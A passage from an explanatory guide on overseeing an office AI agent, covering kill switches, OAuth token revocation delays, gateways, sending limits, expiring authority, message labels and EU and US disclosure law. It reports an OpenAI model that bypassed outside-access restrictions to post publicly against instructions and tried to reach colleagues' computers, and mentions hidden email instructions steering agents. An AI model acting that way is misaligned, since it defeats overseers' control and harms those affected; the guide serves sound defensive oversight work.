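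Developers can also combine the two approaches by having the software end the task itself when a message consists only of the word "stop", without passing the message to the model. Maya would still type in the chat, but the word would work like a button. The software would have to ignore longer messages, or "stop by the warehouse on Thursday" would shut the agent down. Similarly, xAI could let the bot turn off its own background check-ins when a user declines them, but it should not let the bot turn them back on, because hidden instructions in an email might then cause it to do so.

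These repairs make a conversation more reliable for everyday corrections, such as changing the agent's tone or telling it to leave a supplier alone. But they still depend on the agent's software working properly, and people usually need an emergency stop when something is malfunctioning. Maya could use the chat for corrections and also set up a way for her deputy to cut off the agent's access without the agent's cooperation.

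Maya should test the chat before she leaves. Testing it on a few emails would repeat Yue's mistake, because the software condenses a conversation only once it gets long. She could give the agent a copy of a month's mail and a long, harmless sorting job, with an instruction at the start to leave one folder alone. Halfway through, she would send "stop" from her phone and time how long the agent takes to stop. She would then check whether the folder was untouched, and the next morning she would check the mail system's own access records to see whether the agent had accessed the mail again overnight.

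## How to build a kill switch that works

Suppose that on the eighth day of Maya's leave, her agent starts telling suppliers that the company has cancelled their orders. Her deputy needs a kill switch, a control that ends the agent's ability to act whether or not the agent cooperates. Few offices have a single control that does this, because the agent's work is spread across the computer that hosts it, the mail system, the calling service and perhaps other agents. Stopping the work in one of these places can leave it running in the others.

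### What each control leaves running

The mildest control pauses the task. The agent's software stops asking the model for its next step but keeps the conversation, so the deputy can read it and let the work continue if nothing is wrong. The pause doesn't interrupt a step that is already running, so if the agent has just started a program that sends 200 emails, the program may send all 200.

Ending the process (the program running on the host computer) stops more of the agent's activity, provided it also ends any programs the agent started. But it doesn't cancel what the agent has already set up in the mail system. An email scheduled for eight tomorrow morning will still go out. If the agent created an automatic-reply rule in Maya's mailbox, the rule will keep sending replies.

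Scheduled and background jobs can restart an agent after someone stops it. A timer may trigger the restart the next day, or the maker's servers may, as happened with Grok Bot. Somebody has to cancel each job in the place that controls it, which may be the agent's settings, the host computer or the maker's administrative console.

Maya's agent may also have started a second agent to phone the suppliers. The second agent runs in its own process, and possibly under its own account, so it can keep calling after the first has stopped. The deputy can stop it only if they know it exists. The software should record which agent started which and let the deputy stop them all with one command.

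Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how an administrator can disable a single agent, disable the blueprint (the template from which a company creates agents of the same kind), or block sign-ins by every agent identity in the organisation. Blocking every agent identity can still miss some agents, because earlier versions of some Microsoft tools created agents as ordinary applications without agent identities.

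A company should also check what each button does. In the Microsoft 365 admin centre, "Block" normally prevents anyone in the organisation from using an agent. For agents built in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry, however, Microsoft says blocking affects only their availability in Copilot Chat.

### Why a revoked token can still work

The next layer is the agent's access to accounts. Most services issue access tokens under a standard called OAuth, often along with a refresh token. The access token opens the mailbox for perhaps an hour. When it expires, the software uses the refresh token, which lasts longer, to get a new one.

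*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires services that follow it to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. An administrator can therefore revoke an agent's refresh token and receive a confirmation while the agent continues to send email for up to an hour, until its access token expires.

Whether the access token stops working sooner depends on how the mail system checks it. If the token is self-contained, the mail system verifies a digital signature and reads the permissions and expiry time from the token itself. It doesn't contact the identity service that issued the token, so the token keeps working after revocation until it expires. Other tokens are only references, and the mail system has to check with the identity service whether they are still active.

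*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) sets out the standard way to check whether an access token is still valid. A revoked token fails the next time the mail system checks it, but the standard lets the mail system reuse an earlier result to reduce traffic. Richer warns that a revoked token can still work in the meantime. Sensitive systems can check every time, though this adds traffic.

Microsoft uses self-contained tokens, which last an hour by default. To end access before a token expires, its identity service notifies some services directly when an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions, a method called continuous access evaluation. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but says delays of up to 15 minutes are possible.

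The security firm ERNW measured how quickly Microsoft services refused a user account's token after an administrator revoked it. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), published on the firm's blog, Insinuator, reports that Teams and SharePoint usually refused the token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, the mail system, often took up to five minutes. Without revocation notifications, a token could work for up to 90 minutes after revocation. These figures are rough because ERNW made only three measurements per case.

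Many services don't receive the notifications. Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect, 33 supported the method. The program requesting the token must also ask for this protection, and some of Microsoft's own programs regularly didn't. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, fast revocation for applications that sign in as themselves covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the company's common interface to mail, files and other data, and developers have to opt in.

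Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes how an administrator can mark an application as compromised and cut it off quickly. This too works only if the application's tokens carry the right marker, so Maya's company should ask the agent's maker whether they do.

Because Microsoft can revoke tokens quickly in these cases, it no longer relies on expiry and lets some tokens last up to 28 hours. This long lifetime is a problem if an administrator tries to stop the agent with a change that triggers no notification. Microsoft says changes to access policies or group membership can take up to a day to take effect, and advises administrators in a hurry to revoke the user's sessions as well.

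With delegated access, Microsoft issues the agent's token in Maya's name. Revoking all of Maya's sessions would stop the agent from renewing its access, but it would also sign her out on her phone, which is probably acceptable while she is on leave.

It would not affect the agent's separate account with the calling service, or its access to any other service that issues its own tokens. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a common request that a security tool could send to a service to revoke all of a user's tokens there. Until services support something similar, the company needs a list of every account the agent can use and instructions for cutting off each one.

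Product descriptions can hide these details. In a datasheet, the identity software company Okta calls manual deactivation "an instant kill switch", but in the same sentence it promises only to prevent new token requests and future authorisations. According to an Okta support page, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and its authorization server by hand, and existing tokens work until they expire or somebody revokes them. Okta has also announced a feature called Universal Logout, which it says can instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens. A buyer should test that claim on the services its agents use.

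### Blocking the agent at the gateway

A gateway can block the next tool call even if the agent's token is still valid. The agent keeps running and may make more calls, but they won't reach the accounts.

This works only for calls that pass through the gateway. If the agent holds a token that the mail system accepts directly, it may be able to bypass the gateway. It is safer for the gateway to keep the tokens and never give them to the agent. Where the platform allows it, the company can also set the mail system to accept the agent's token only from the gateway's network address. In ERNW's tests, Microsoft's services enforced location rules immediately in every measurement.

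In an emergency, the deputy should start with the gateway, because it acts fastest, then revoke the tokens, cancel the scheduled jobs, stop the other agents and end the process itself. One button can trigger all five steps, but it should show which ones succeeded. If it displays "stopped" after reaching only three of the five systems, the deputy will not check the other two.

### How many messages a delay allows

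Suppose the agent sends 20 messages a minute, and the deputy takes 90 seconds to notice the problem and 60 seconds to reach the switch. Even if the switch works at once, the agent will have sent 50 messages in those two and a half minutes.

If the switch only blocks new tokens, an agent that received a 60-minute token just before the deputy pressed it can continue for another hour and send 1,200 more messages, for a worst case of 1,250. The total would be 150 with the five-minute delay that ERNW often saw in Exchange, and 350 with Microsoft's 15 minutes.

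In this case, a switch that takes effect immediately prevents 1,200 messages, while a deputy who reaches the switch 30 seconds sooner prevents only ten.

A sending limit reduces the damage in both cases. Maya's agent normally sends suppliers about 30 emails a day, so it doesn't need to be able to send 20 a minute.

| Sending limit | Messages if the switch works at once | Messages if a 60-minute token must expire |
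|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1,250 |
| One message every 30 seconds | 5 | 125 |
| 30 messages in any 60 minutes | 30 | 60 |
| Both limits | 5 | 35 |

The 30-second limit slows the agent in the first few minutes, when it could otherwise use up its whole hourly allowance in 90 seconds. The hourly limit then caps the total if the agent keeps sending steadily.

The gateway or the mail system has to enforce these limits, and it should count recipients, since one email can go to 500 people. Even then, a limit can't make any single message less harmful, and the agent can accept a bad price in one email.

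Nobody appears to have published a test that times an office agent's shutdown from the moment a person notices a problem to the agent's last action. ERNW's figures cover only token revocation. A company can run its own test by having the agent send a numbered message to an internal address every ten seconds. The deputy then uses the switch without warning, and the last number to arrive shows how long the shutdown took. The test should include a scheduled email, a second agent and a telephone call, because a switch that stops ordinary email may not stop any of these.

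### Who may press it, and what a false stop costs

Maya's manager and security staff may need the switch, as well as Maya and her deputy. The manager can speak for the company if a supplier complains, and security staff can reach the tokens and may be on call at night. Any of these people should be able to stop the agent without asking the others, because finding the right person takes time and a mistaken stop is usually easier to repair than 1,250 emails.

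Restarting the agent should require more authority than stopping it. In Microsoft's system, an agent may have an owner, who manages its technical settings, in addition to its sponsor. Both can disable the agent from their own account page, and Microsoft says this has the same effect as an administrator disabling it.

A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake has to ask an owner or administrator to restore it, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) from Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft's description of the roles also reserves re-enabling for owners, not sponsors, but its re-enabling instructions for the account page are addressed to both. A company should find out whether sponsors can re-enable an agent before one of them has to disable it.

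Colleagues who receive a strange message from the agent could have a milder control that holds its outgoing messages for 15 minutes and alerts the deputy. If someone uses it by mistake, a few emails arrive late.

Stopping the agent completely at the wrong moment does more harm. The agent may have cancelled Maya's old flight but not yet booked the new one. A supplier on the phone with the agent may hear the line go dead mid-sentence and assume the company hung up.

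Restoring access also takes time. Microsoft says that after an administrator re-enables a disabled user, Teams and SharePoint typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change and Exchange takes 35 to 40. Disabling Maya's whole account over a false alarm would hold up her email for at least that long. It's better to disable only the agent if the company can.

Only security staff should be able to stop every agent in the company. Microsoft warns that doing so may cause some of its own products to fail silently and may lead to more help desk complaints. It adds that teams may respond to a block on agent identities by building agents as ordinary applications, which are harder to recognise.

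### Stopping at once or in good order

An immediate shutdown stops the agent even if it is in the middle of a task, which can leave a booking half-finished. An orderly shutdown avoids this by giving the agent time to finish or undo its current step, close the conversation and leave a note of what remains. But it relies on software that may be the cause of the problem. If an outsider has hijacked an agent that sends 20 messages a minute, a 30-second orderly shutdown allows ten more messages.

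The company can combine an immediate cutoff with an orderly shutdown. The gateway would immediately block all outgoing messages and payments but give the agent 30 seconds to release a reservation or save its notes. The software would then end the process, whether or not the agent had finished. At any sign of hijacking, the deputy would skip the 30 seconds.

During a phone call, the calling service could play a recorded message, such as "This automated call has to end, and a colleague will ring you back", then hang up. The model wouldn't speak the message, so it couldn't agree to anything in those last seconds. Developers can also make tasks safe to interrupt, for instance by having the agent book the new flight before cancelling the old one.

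Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can interrupt them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. The article sets no time limit for stopping and doesn't specify which accounts, jobs or tokens the stop must cover.

High-risk systems include those that employers use to select applicants or evaluate staff. An agent that only answers suppliers and arranges deliveries would not normally be high-risk, but it could become so if Maya's company also had it rank job applicants. The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in force since 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment,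 and the 2028 date covers AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery.

### Permission that runs out

All of these controls depend on somebody noticing a problem. If the agent goes wrong at ten in the evening and the deputy first looks at eight the next morning, it could send 12,000 messages in between, or 300 even with both sending limits in place.

Expiring authority means the agent's permission lapses at a set time unless a person renews it. Maya's company could set the expiry for ten o'clock each working morning. At nine, the gateway sends her deputy a renewal request, and at half past nine it sends one to Maya. If neither renews by ten, the gateway stops passing the agent's calls and Maya's ordinary out-of-office reply takes over. The agent therefore stops when its supervisors can't be reached, whereas with only a kill switch it would carry on.

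Short-lived tokens alone don't make an agent's authority expire. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention them as a way to limit how long access survives a revocation, but the agent's software can renew them automatically with its refresh token. With expiring authority, a person has to renew the permission, in an application the agent has no login for.

Existing controls on an agent's lifetime mostly address abandoned agents. Entra Diff's machine-written summary of Microsoft's documentation describes a trial policy that notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. An agent that stayed active while its supervisor was ill would not trigger the policy.

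Microsoft also offers a process that automatically transfers an agent to a new sponsor when the old one leaves or changes role. This keeps someone responsible for the agent, at least on paper, but the agent keeps working even if the new sponsor has never looked at it. If the agent's authority expired unless renewed, the new sponsor would have to decide whether it should continue.

Daily renewal will cause some unwanted stops. Over Maya's ten working days, a deputy who forgets one renewal in 20 has about a 40% chance of missing at least one. Maya can sometimes step in, and a lapse at 10 a.m. is easy to repair because people are at their desks. The company could let the permission lapse every Friday evening, since nobody plans to supervise the agent over the weekend.

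The deputy may also start to renew permission by reflex, just as people do when approving requests. The renewal request should therefore summarise what the agent has done, such as "34 messages sent yesterday, two refused, one new recipient". The deputy also needs the kill switch, because an agent that goes wrong at five past ten still has almost a day before its permission lapses.

### After the stop

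The first job is to keep the evidence. Microsoft says that deleting an agent made with its Agent Builder tool is irreversible and also removes the associated files. Blocking or disabling the agent keeps them. Before anyone restarts anything, the deputy should also have somebody save the agent's conversation, the gateway's log and the mail system's list of sent messages.

The list of sent messages should come from the mail system, since the agent's own account may be incomplete. The deputy can then sort the messages by the harm they could do. Suppliers who received a false cancellation need a phone call the same day, before they sell the parts to someone else. A person should make these calls to say which message was wrong and confirm the correct order. Suppliers who received an ordinary "Thanks, received" need no correction.

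A slow switch also leaves the deputy with more messages to check. At two minutes each, 50 messages would take an hour and 40 minutes, and 1,250 would take nearly 42 hours.

People who have read a message still know what it said after it is withdrawn. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal test of a model built to work for very long periods. The task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only in Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, and posted on GitHub.

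OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by a rival company's AI model, which had found the post and built on its method.

After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session, because a series of steps can produce a result nobody would have approved even when each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

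OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The account gives no detection rates or shutdown times, and OpenAI graded its own results. One of the misses it rated low-severity was a failed attempt to get into other employees' computers, which an ordinary office might take more seriously.

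The replay is still a good example for Maya's company to follow. Before the agent restarts, somebody should be able to explain why it sent the cancellations. They should then give a copy of the agent the same emails, with sending disabled, and see whether it drafts a cancellation again. One run without a cancellation isn't enough, because a model can respond differently each time. They also need to clear any unfinished tasks, or the agent may resume its list of cancellations.

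Access can return in stages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that when OpenAI restarted some of its research systems in August 2026, it first restored a more limited way to run code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. Maya's agent could spend its first day back reading and drafting, then send only the fixed texts she approved, and write to suppliers again once her deputy has checked a day's drafts. If nobody finds the cause in the remaining six days, the agent should stay off until Maya is back.

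## The view that colleagues should see and supervise the agent

When Maya's agent sent the false cancellations, the suppliers knew about them before her deputy did. Maya can't watch her agent while she is on leave, and her deputy sees only part of its work, but every message it sends has at least one reader. Supporters of open supervision want those readers to help supervise the agent, and argue that colleagues should know which messages come from an agent, who is responsible for it and how to stop it.

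### What recipients can catch

A recipient often knows something that the agent and the deputy don't. If the agent tells the warehouse that Thursday's delivery is off, the manager may know whether that's true because she has just spoken to the driver. Checking the message takes her almost no extra effort, because she has to read it anyway.

She is more likely to question it if she knows an agent wrote it. If it seems to come from Maya, she may assume Maya has newer information, or hesitate to disturb Maya's holiday. A label and the deputy's name would let her report her doubt in a minute.

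Recipients can only catch an error after the message has arrived, and they will miss some errors altogether. A supplier who reads that the company accepts a higher price has no reason to complain, so prices still need an approval gate. Someone who asks a question may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. At Meta, an employee followed an agent's bad advice even though a label marked the post as automated. Colleagues are most useful for catching errors in things they already know, such as dates, quantities and who is working on what.

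### Declaring the agent

At a gaming media company in Shandong, in eastern China, an AI copy of an employee who resigned answers routine questions from staff, organises spreadsheets, prepares presentations and sends calendar invitations. The Chinese news site ECNS reports that the copy introduces itself with "Hello, I am the digital avatar of former employee (XX)". An anonymous source at the company says the former employee agreed to the copy, but admits that it is not as smart as he was.

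That greeting makes clear that the reader is dealing with a copy of the man, but it doesn't name anyone who can correct the copy. Someone who receives a calendar invitation from the copy may also never have seen the greeting. A declaration works better if it appears on every message and names a responsible person.

The agent's name can give colleagues some of this information. *Agent design*, a developer guide from the workplace chat company Slack, recommends names that describe a function, such as "Recruit Assistant", and a picture that is clearly not of a person. "Purchasing agent (for Maya)" would fit. Slack's *Understand app permissions* explains that members can also look up an installed app to see who installed it and what information it can access. But the installer may be an administrator who has never met Maya, so colleagues still need her deputy's name.

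Giving the agent its own account makes it easier to recognise but creates a new risk. Microsoft warns that such an agent may have access to material that some people in a conversation aren't allowed to see, and may use it in a reply. If one colleague forwards it a salary list, another could get a figure from that list by asking an innocent question. Colleagues therefore need to know what they shouldn't share with the agent.

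They also need to know what the agent may decide. If everyone in purchasing knows that it isn't allowed to accept a price without her deputy's approval, anyone who sees it do so can report a fault without having to judge whether the price was good.

Some companies might add a shared channel where the software posts each of the agent's actions, but few people will read it. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Victoria Weller, head of operations at the voice company ElevenLabs, says staff could no longer read every Slack channel after the company grew to about 800 people. An agent now turns updates from 100 channels into a podcast for them. An activity channel is still useful to a colleague who wants to check what the agent told a supplier on Tuesday, but the company shouldn't count on anyone watching it. The entries also need care, because "wrote to occupational health" reveals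 something about Maya even if the channel doesn't show the message.

Finally, colleagues need a way to intervene. Slack's *Governance and trust* recommends that developers put pause, resume and stop buttons on the agent's home page in Slack. The company then has to decide who may use them. For most colleagues, the temporary hold that alerts the deputy is enough.

In Microsoft Teams, an administrator can also let people delete a bot's messages, which removes an error from view but doesn't prevent the bot from making another. Microsoft's *Allow users to delete bot messages in Teams* says this setting is off by default and that, once it is on, anyone in the chat can use it, including guests from outside the company.

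### How chat and email systems mark the sender

How a company connects an agent largely determines whether recipients can see that the agent sent a message. The table draws on the makers' documentation: Slack's design guide and *chat.postMessage method*, the developer guides for Google's workplace chat, Google's *Let users delegate access to a Gmail account*, and Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user*.

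| System | The agent sends as itself | The agent sends for a person | How the agent can disappear from view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | The app's name and picture | Developers should add "on behalf of [user]" | With an extra permission, an app can post under the user's name and photo |
| Google Chat | "App" appears beside its name | The app's name appears beside the user's | For actions that use administrator rights, people see only that an administrator acted |
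| Gmail | The address of the agent's own account | By default, the addresses of both the owner and the delegate | A setting shows only the owner's address |
| Outlook | The address of the agent's own account | With "Send on Behalf", both names | With "Send As", only the apparent sender's name |

When an app sends a message for a user, Google Chat automatically adds the app's name, so the developer can't forget to. Slack leaves more to the developer. It allows posts that look like a user's own only if the user has agreed, and says the app should make this very clear to the user in advance. An app also can't delete such a post with Slack's ordinary delete command, so an agent that posted as Maya would have trouble removing a mistaken post.

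Slack also lets outside AI programs, including Claude and Perplexity, send messages with the user's own token. Slack's audit logs record this activity, which helps administrators but not colleagues reading the channel. One small tool listed in the software directory Glama adds a robot icon to each message it sends with a user's token, so that readers don't think a human wrote it.

The email settings predate office agents. Google's *New controls for displaying sender attribution for shared mailboxes* (2020) justifies hiding the delegate on the grounds that customers who write to an address such as "info@" should treat every reply as equally valid, whether Sally or Jim wrote it. That makes sense when Sally and Jim do the same job, but a supplier who writes to Maya may care a good deal whether Maya or an agent replies.

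Gmail's setting also applies only to a delegate with an account in the same organisation. An agent that sends with Maya's token is not a delegate, so the setting would not reveal it. In Outlook, an employee can grant "Send on Behalf" herself, but only an administrator can grant "Send As". Maya's company could give the agent its own account and "Send on Behalf" permission for her mailbox, so that suppliers see both names. It should also check for applications with broader rights, because Microsoft lets some send email as anyone in the organisation.

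Microsoft Teams has a label for AI-generated messages from bots. According to Microsoft's *Bot messages with AI-generated content*, one toolkit adds the label automatically, while developers who use another have to add it themselves. Microsoft recommends the label but doesn't require it.

Microsoft (2026) announced that Teams would detect and label external assistant bots in meetings, and let the organiser admit, refuse or remove them. It planned to complete the rollout by October 2026. Topedia's *Meeting Bot Detection in Microsoft Teams* notes that the feature doesn't affect bots that an organisation manages itself. So if Maya's company sent its own agent to her team's weekly meeting, somebody would have to announce it.

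### Three labels

The label "AI-generated" is too vague to help the recipient of a work message, because it covers both an email that a person checked word for word and one that nobody has seen. Slack's guide makes part of this distinction, with one label for actions on a user's behalf and another for content the user hasn't reviewed. A company that lets agents work both with and without supervision needs three labels.

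| Label | What happened before sending | What the recipient should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Drafted by AI, approved by Sam" | A named person approved this text | Treat it as Sam's message |
| "Sent by Maya's agent, supervised by Sam" | Nobody approved the text, but Sam is following the agent's work | Tell Sam promptly about anything odd |
| "Sent by Maya's agent, unattended" | Nobody approved the text, and nobody is watching now | Confirm anything important with a person before acting on it |

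"Sam" is the name of Maya's deputy from here on.

The gateway or the mail system should add the label, because a model that writes its own label can leave it out or get it wrong. Hidden instructions in a supplier's email might lead the model to add a false "approved by Sam". The gateway or mail system has a record of whether Sam approved the exact text and whether Sam is on duty. When Sam goes home at six, the label on later messages should automatically change to "unattended".

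An approval label still doesn't show how carefully Sam read the message. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and a label with their names on it would have made that command look safer than it was.

People will also stop noticing a label that looks the same on every message. They are more likely to notice a short line at the top, worded differently for each of the three cases, than a grey paragraph at the bottom. The company could reserve a coloured warning for unattended messages that ask the recipient to do something.

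### The deputy's job

A deputy does a different job from the sponsor, who is formally accountable for an agent in Microsoft's scheme. A sponsor might be responsible for 20 agents and never read a message from any of them. As the deputy, Sam follows one agent's work for two weeks and should know enough about purchasing to notice when it goes wrong.

Sam also needs the authority to act. If Maya may approve orders up to €20,000 and Sam only up to €5,000, Sam's limit shouldn't rise just because the agent asks Sam for approval. Before Maya leaves, she and Sam should go through the open orders, agree which messages Sam won't read, and choose somebody to take over if Sam is ill.

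When a colleague reports a strange message, Sam should deal with it and then tell the colleague what happened, because people who never hear back are unlikely to report the next one.

Supervising the agent takes time from Sam's own job. The daily half-hour of approvals adds up to five hours over Maya's leave, and ten reports at ten minutes each would add another hour and 40 minutes. If the company treats this as a favour, it hides the fact that the agent has moved some of Maya's work to Sam.

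Supporters can answer that somebody usually covers for an absent colleague anyway, and that supervising the agent may take less time than doing her job. They may well be right, but a company can find out only if Sam records the hours. Sam's manager should also take some other work off Sam for the fortnight. If supervision takes longer than ordinary cover would, an out-of-office message and a human stand-in are better.

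### Why somebody has to be in charge

If every colleague can report the agent, each may assume that someone else will. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to a person who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The groups compared were small. A questionable email from an agent is also much less urgent than a seizure, so colleagues have even less reason to interrupt their work to report it.

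Suppose the agent sends a wrong delivery date to 12 people, each with a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 72%. If each expects the others to report it and the individual chance drops to 3%, the chance of any report falls to about 31%.

Naming Sam solves part of this problem, because people then know where to send a report and one person has to deal with it. But it doesn't make anyone send one. A one-click report button would help, as would a visible note that someone has already reported the message. A note that says only "12 people have seen this" would probably make the problem worse.

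### When an agent seems to speak for the company

A legal commentary in the National Law Review warns employers that messages from agents with human names, company email addresses and corporate signatures can look exactly like a person's. Its main example is an employee who asks such an agent about medical leave or a job adjustment and is told yes. It urges employers to consider whether that answer could bind the company as a human representative's would.

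The same question arises with suppliers. In many legal systems, a deal can bind a company even if the person who agreed to it had no permission to do so, provided the company's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe they had it. An acceptance sent from Maya's address, with her title beneath it, gives the supplier a fairly good argument that the company is bound.

Labeling a message "sent by an AI agent" may not defeat that argument, since the supplier can reply that the company chose to let the agent write. A clear limit helps more. If suppliers learn before Maya leaves that only messages approved by Sam can accept a price, they will find it harder to claim that they relied on anything else. Companies should still ask a lawyer how this works in their own country.

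The commentary also says that the employee who deployed an agent is responsible for its mistakes. That would be hard on Maya if Sam approved the message while she was away. Before she leaves, the company should put in writing which decisions become Sam's responsibility.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires disclosure of some uses of AI, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. A provider, roughly the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people who interact with it directly know that it is AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists AI agents among the systems covered. The requirement does not apply where the use of AI is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, an exception that another law firm, William Fry, calls narrow.

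Companies that only use an AI system, called deployers, have different duties. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, they must inform people about deepfakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. These duties don't cover an ordinary email about a delivery, so if Maya's company bought its agent, the duty to make the agent recognisable in such an email falls mainly on the maker. But Addleshaw Goddard notes that one organisation can hold both roles, so a company that builds its own agent may have the provider's duty as well.

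If the agent makes a telephone call in a copy of Maya's voice, the company itself would probably have to disclose that the voice is a copy, because the Act counts audio as a deepfake if it resembles a real person and would falsely seem authentic. This duty doesn't apply to a synthetic voice that doesn't resemble anyone, though the provider's duty still does.

Article 50 protects "natural persons", which includes employees, and has no exception for messages between colleagues. A company could argue that staff who have read a handover notice find it obvious that they are dealing with an agent, but the argument is weak if the message carries only Maya's name. In doubtful cases, the company should consult the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* says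 the guidelines are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

In the United States, the federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally forbids calls to mobile phones with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has consented or there is an emergency. It also restricts such calls to homes. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The FCC's rules require such calls to begin by identifying the business responsible, but this doesn't necessarily reveal that the voice is artificial. In August 2024 the FCC proposed a separate duty to disclose AI-generated calls. A company should check the status of that proposal before its agent phones American numbers.

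The American rules depend mainly on the kind of telephone line and on consent. Working for the same company doesn't exempt a call to a colleague's mobile. The restriction often doesn't cover calls to a supplier's office landline. A supplier who gave Maya a mobile number for questions about orders has probably consented to calls about them, but not to sales calls. Courts may also disagree with the FCC's reading of the Act, since the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to follow it.

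### How people respond to disclosed AI

Labels can make people trust the sender less. In a study published in 2025, Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman asked 1,100 professionals about congratulatory messages written with different amounts of AI help. They found that 83% considered a supervisor sincere when the supervisor had used only a little AI help, but only 40% to 52% did when AI had done most of the writing.

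Congratulations are an unusually hard test because people value them for the effort someone took to write them. Few people care whether an email confirming a delivery is sincere. The result is a good reason for Maya to write birthday messages, condolences and thank-you notes herself.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found a similar loss of trust in 13 experiments, also published in 2025, when people learned that somebody had used AI for their work. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the person admitted it. Maya's company can tell suppliers now or risk that they find out later. If her agent writes to the same supplier 20 times, that supplier is fairly likely to find out.

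In 2024, Joanne Leong and colleagues at Microsoft Research reported on two kinds of AI stand-in for meetings. A "Ditto" looked and sounded like the absent teammate, and a "Delegate" did not. After focus groups with 24 people, the researchers had ten teams (39 people) from a large technology company hold meetings with stand-ins that a hidden person controlled. The Ditto showed more promise in making people feel that their teammate was present and in gaining their trust. Participants raised concerns about etiquette, accountability and the absent person's reputation.

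That trust is a problem if colleagues are meant to supervise the agent. They may question a lookalike less, even though copying Maya's face doesn't make her agent's answers more accurate. Because a person controlled the stand-ins, the study also can't show how teams would cope with a real agent's mistakes.

None of these studies measured whether labels helped recipients catch errors, which is what supporters of open supervision most need to know. A company could test this by sending colleagues messages with harmless mistakes, such as a meeting in a room that doesn't exist, labeling half of them, and comparing how many in each group are reported.

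### Employees who don't want a copy

The Shandong company had its former employee's consent, but other companies might not ask for it. According to ECNS, the idea spread through colleague.skill, a free program that researcher Zhou Tianyi of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote in four hours. Users upload a colleague's chat logs, reports and other documents, and the program produces an agent that copies how the person worked and wrote. Zhou wanted to preserve knowledge that companies lose when people leave.

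Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, objects to companies using an AI copy of an employee indefinitely without paying that person. To counter this, she wrote a program that rewrites an employee's documents so that they look complete but leave out the useful knowledge. When China Daily gave it detailed advice on how to open a feature article, the program reduced the advice to a remark that openings "can take different forms". A company that forces employees to contribute to their own copies may get a lot of material like this.

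British employees may also be entitled to refuse to help create a digital copy of themselves. Brennan (2026), in *AI ‘digital Twins’ In The Workplace*, argues that refusing is unlikely to be a fundamental breach of contract unless the contract clearly requires cooperation. An employer that insists without a legal basis risks grievances and possibly claims of constructive dismissal, in which an employee resigns and argues that the employer forced them out. Brennan also asks whether employees could reasonably expect their everyday work messages to become training material, and what happens to a copy after the employee leaves.

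Maya's agent can look up delivery dates and write in a plain style under its own name, without imitating her. This loses some of the warmth that suppliers are used to, but makes the agent easier for colleagues to recognise. If Maya agrees to a copy of her voice or style, the agreement should last only for this fortnight's leave.

### Maya's handover notice

Maya could send this notice to her colleagues the day before she leaves:

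> Maya is on leave and will be back on the 14th. Until then, an AI agent will handle part of her work, and its emails will show the sender as "Purchasing agent on behalf of Maya". It can read her work inbox, so please don't email her anything private until she returns. On its own, it may send standard acknowledgements, move internal meetings and answer routine questions from the purchasing team. It may accept a price or delivery date, or change an order, only in a message that Sam has approved, which will have Sam's name at the top. If it phones you, it will say that it is an automated caller, and nothing it says on the call commits the company. Sam supervises it from nine to six on working days. Outside those hours its messages are marked "unattended", so please check anything important with Sam before you act on it. If a message looks wrong, even if you aren't sure, please ring Sam or press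 "Hold", which stops the agent's outgoing messages for 15 minutes and alerts Sam. If Sam is away, please contact Maya's manager.

Suppliers should get a shorter version with Sam's number, the limits on what the agent may accept and the rule about phone calls. They don't need the "Hold" button, which a supplier in a dispute with the company could misuse.

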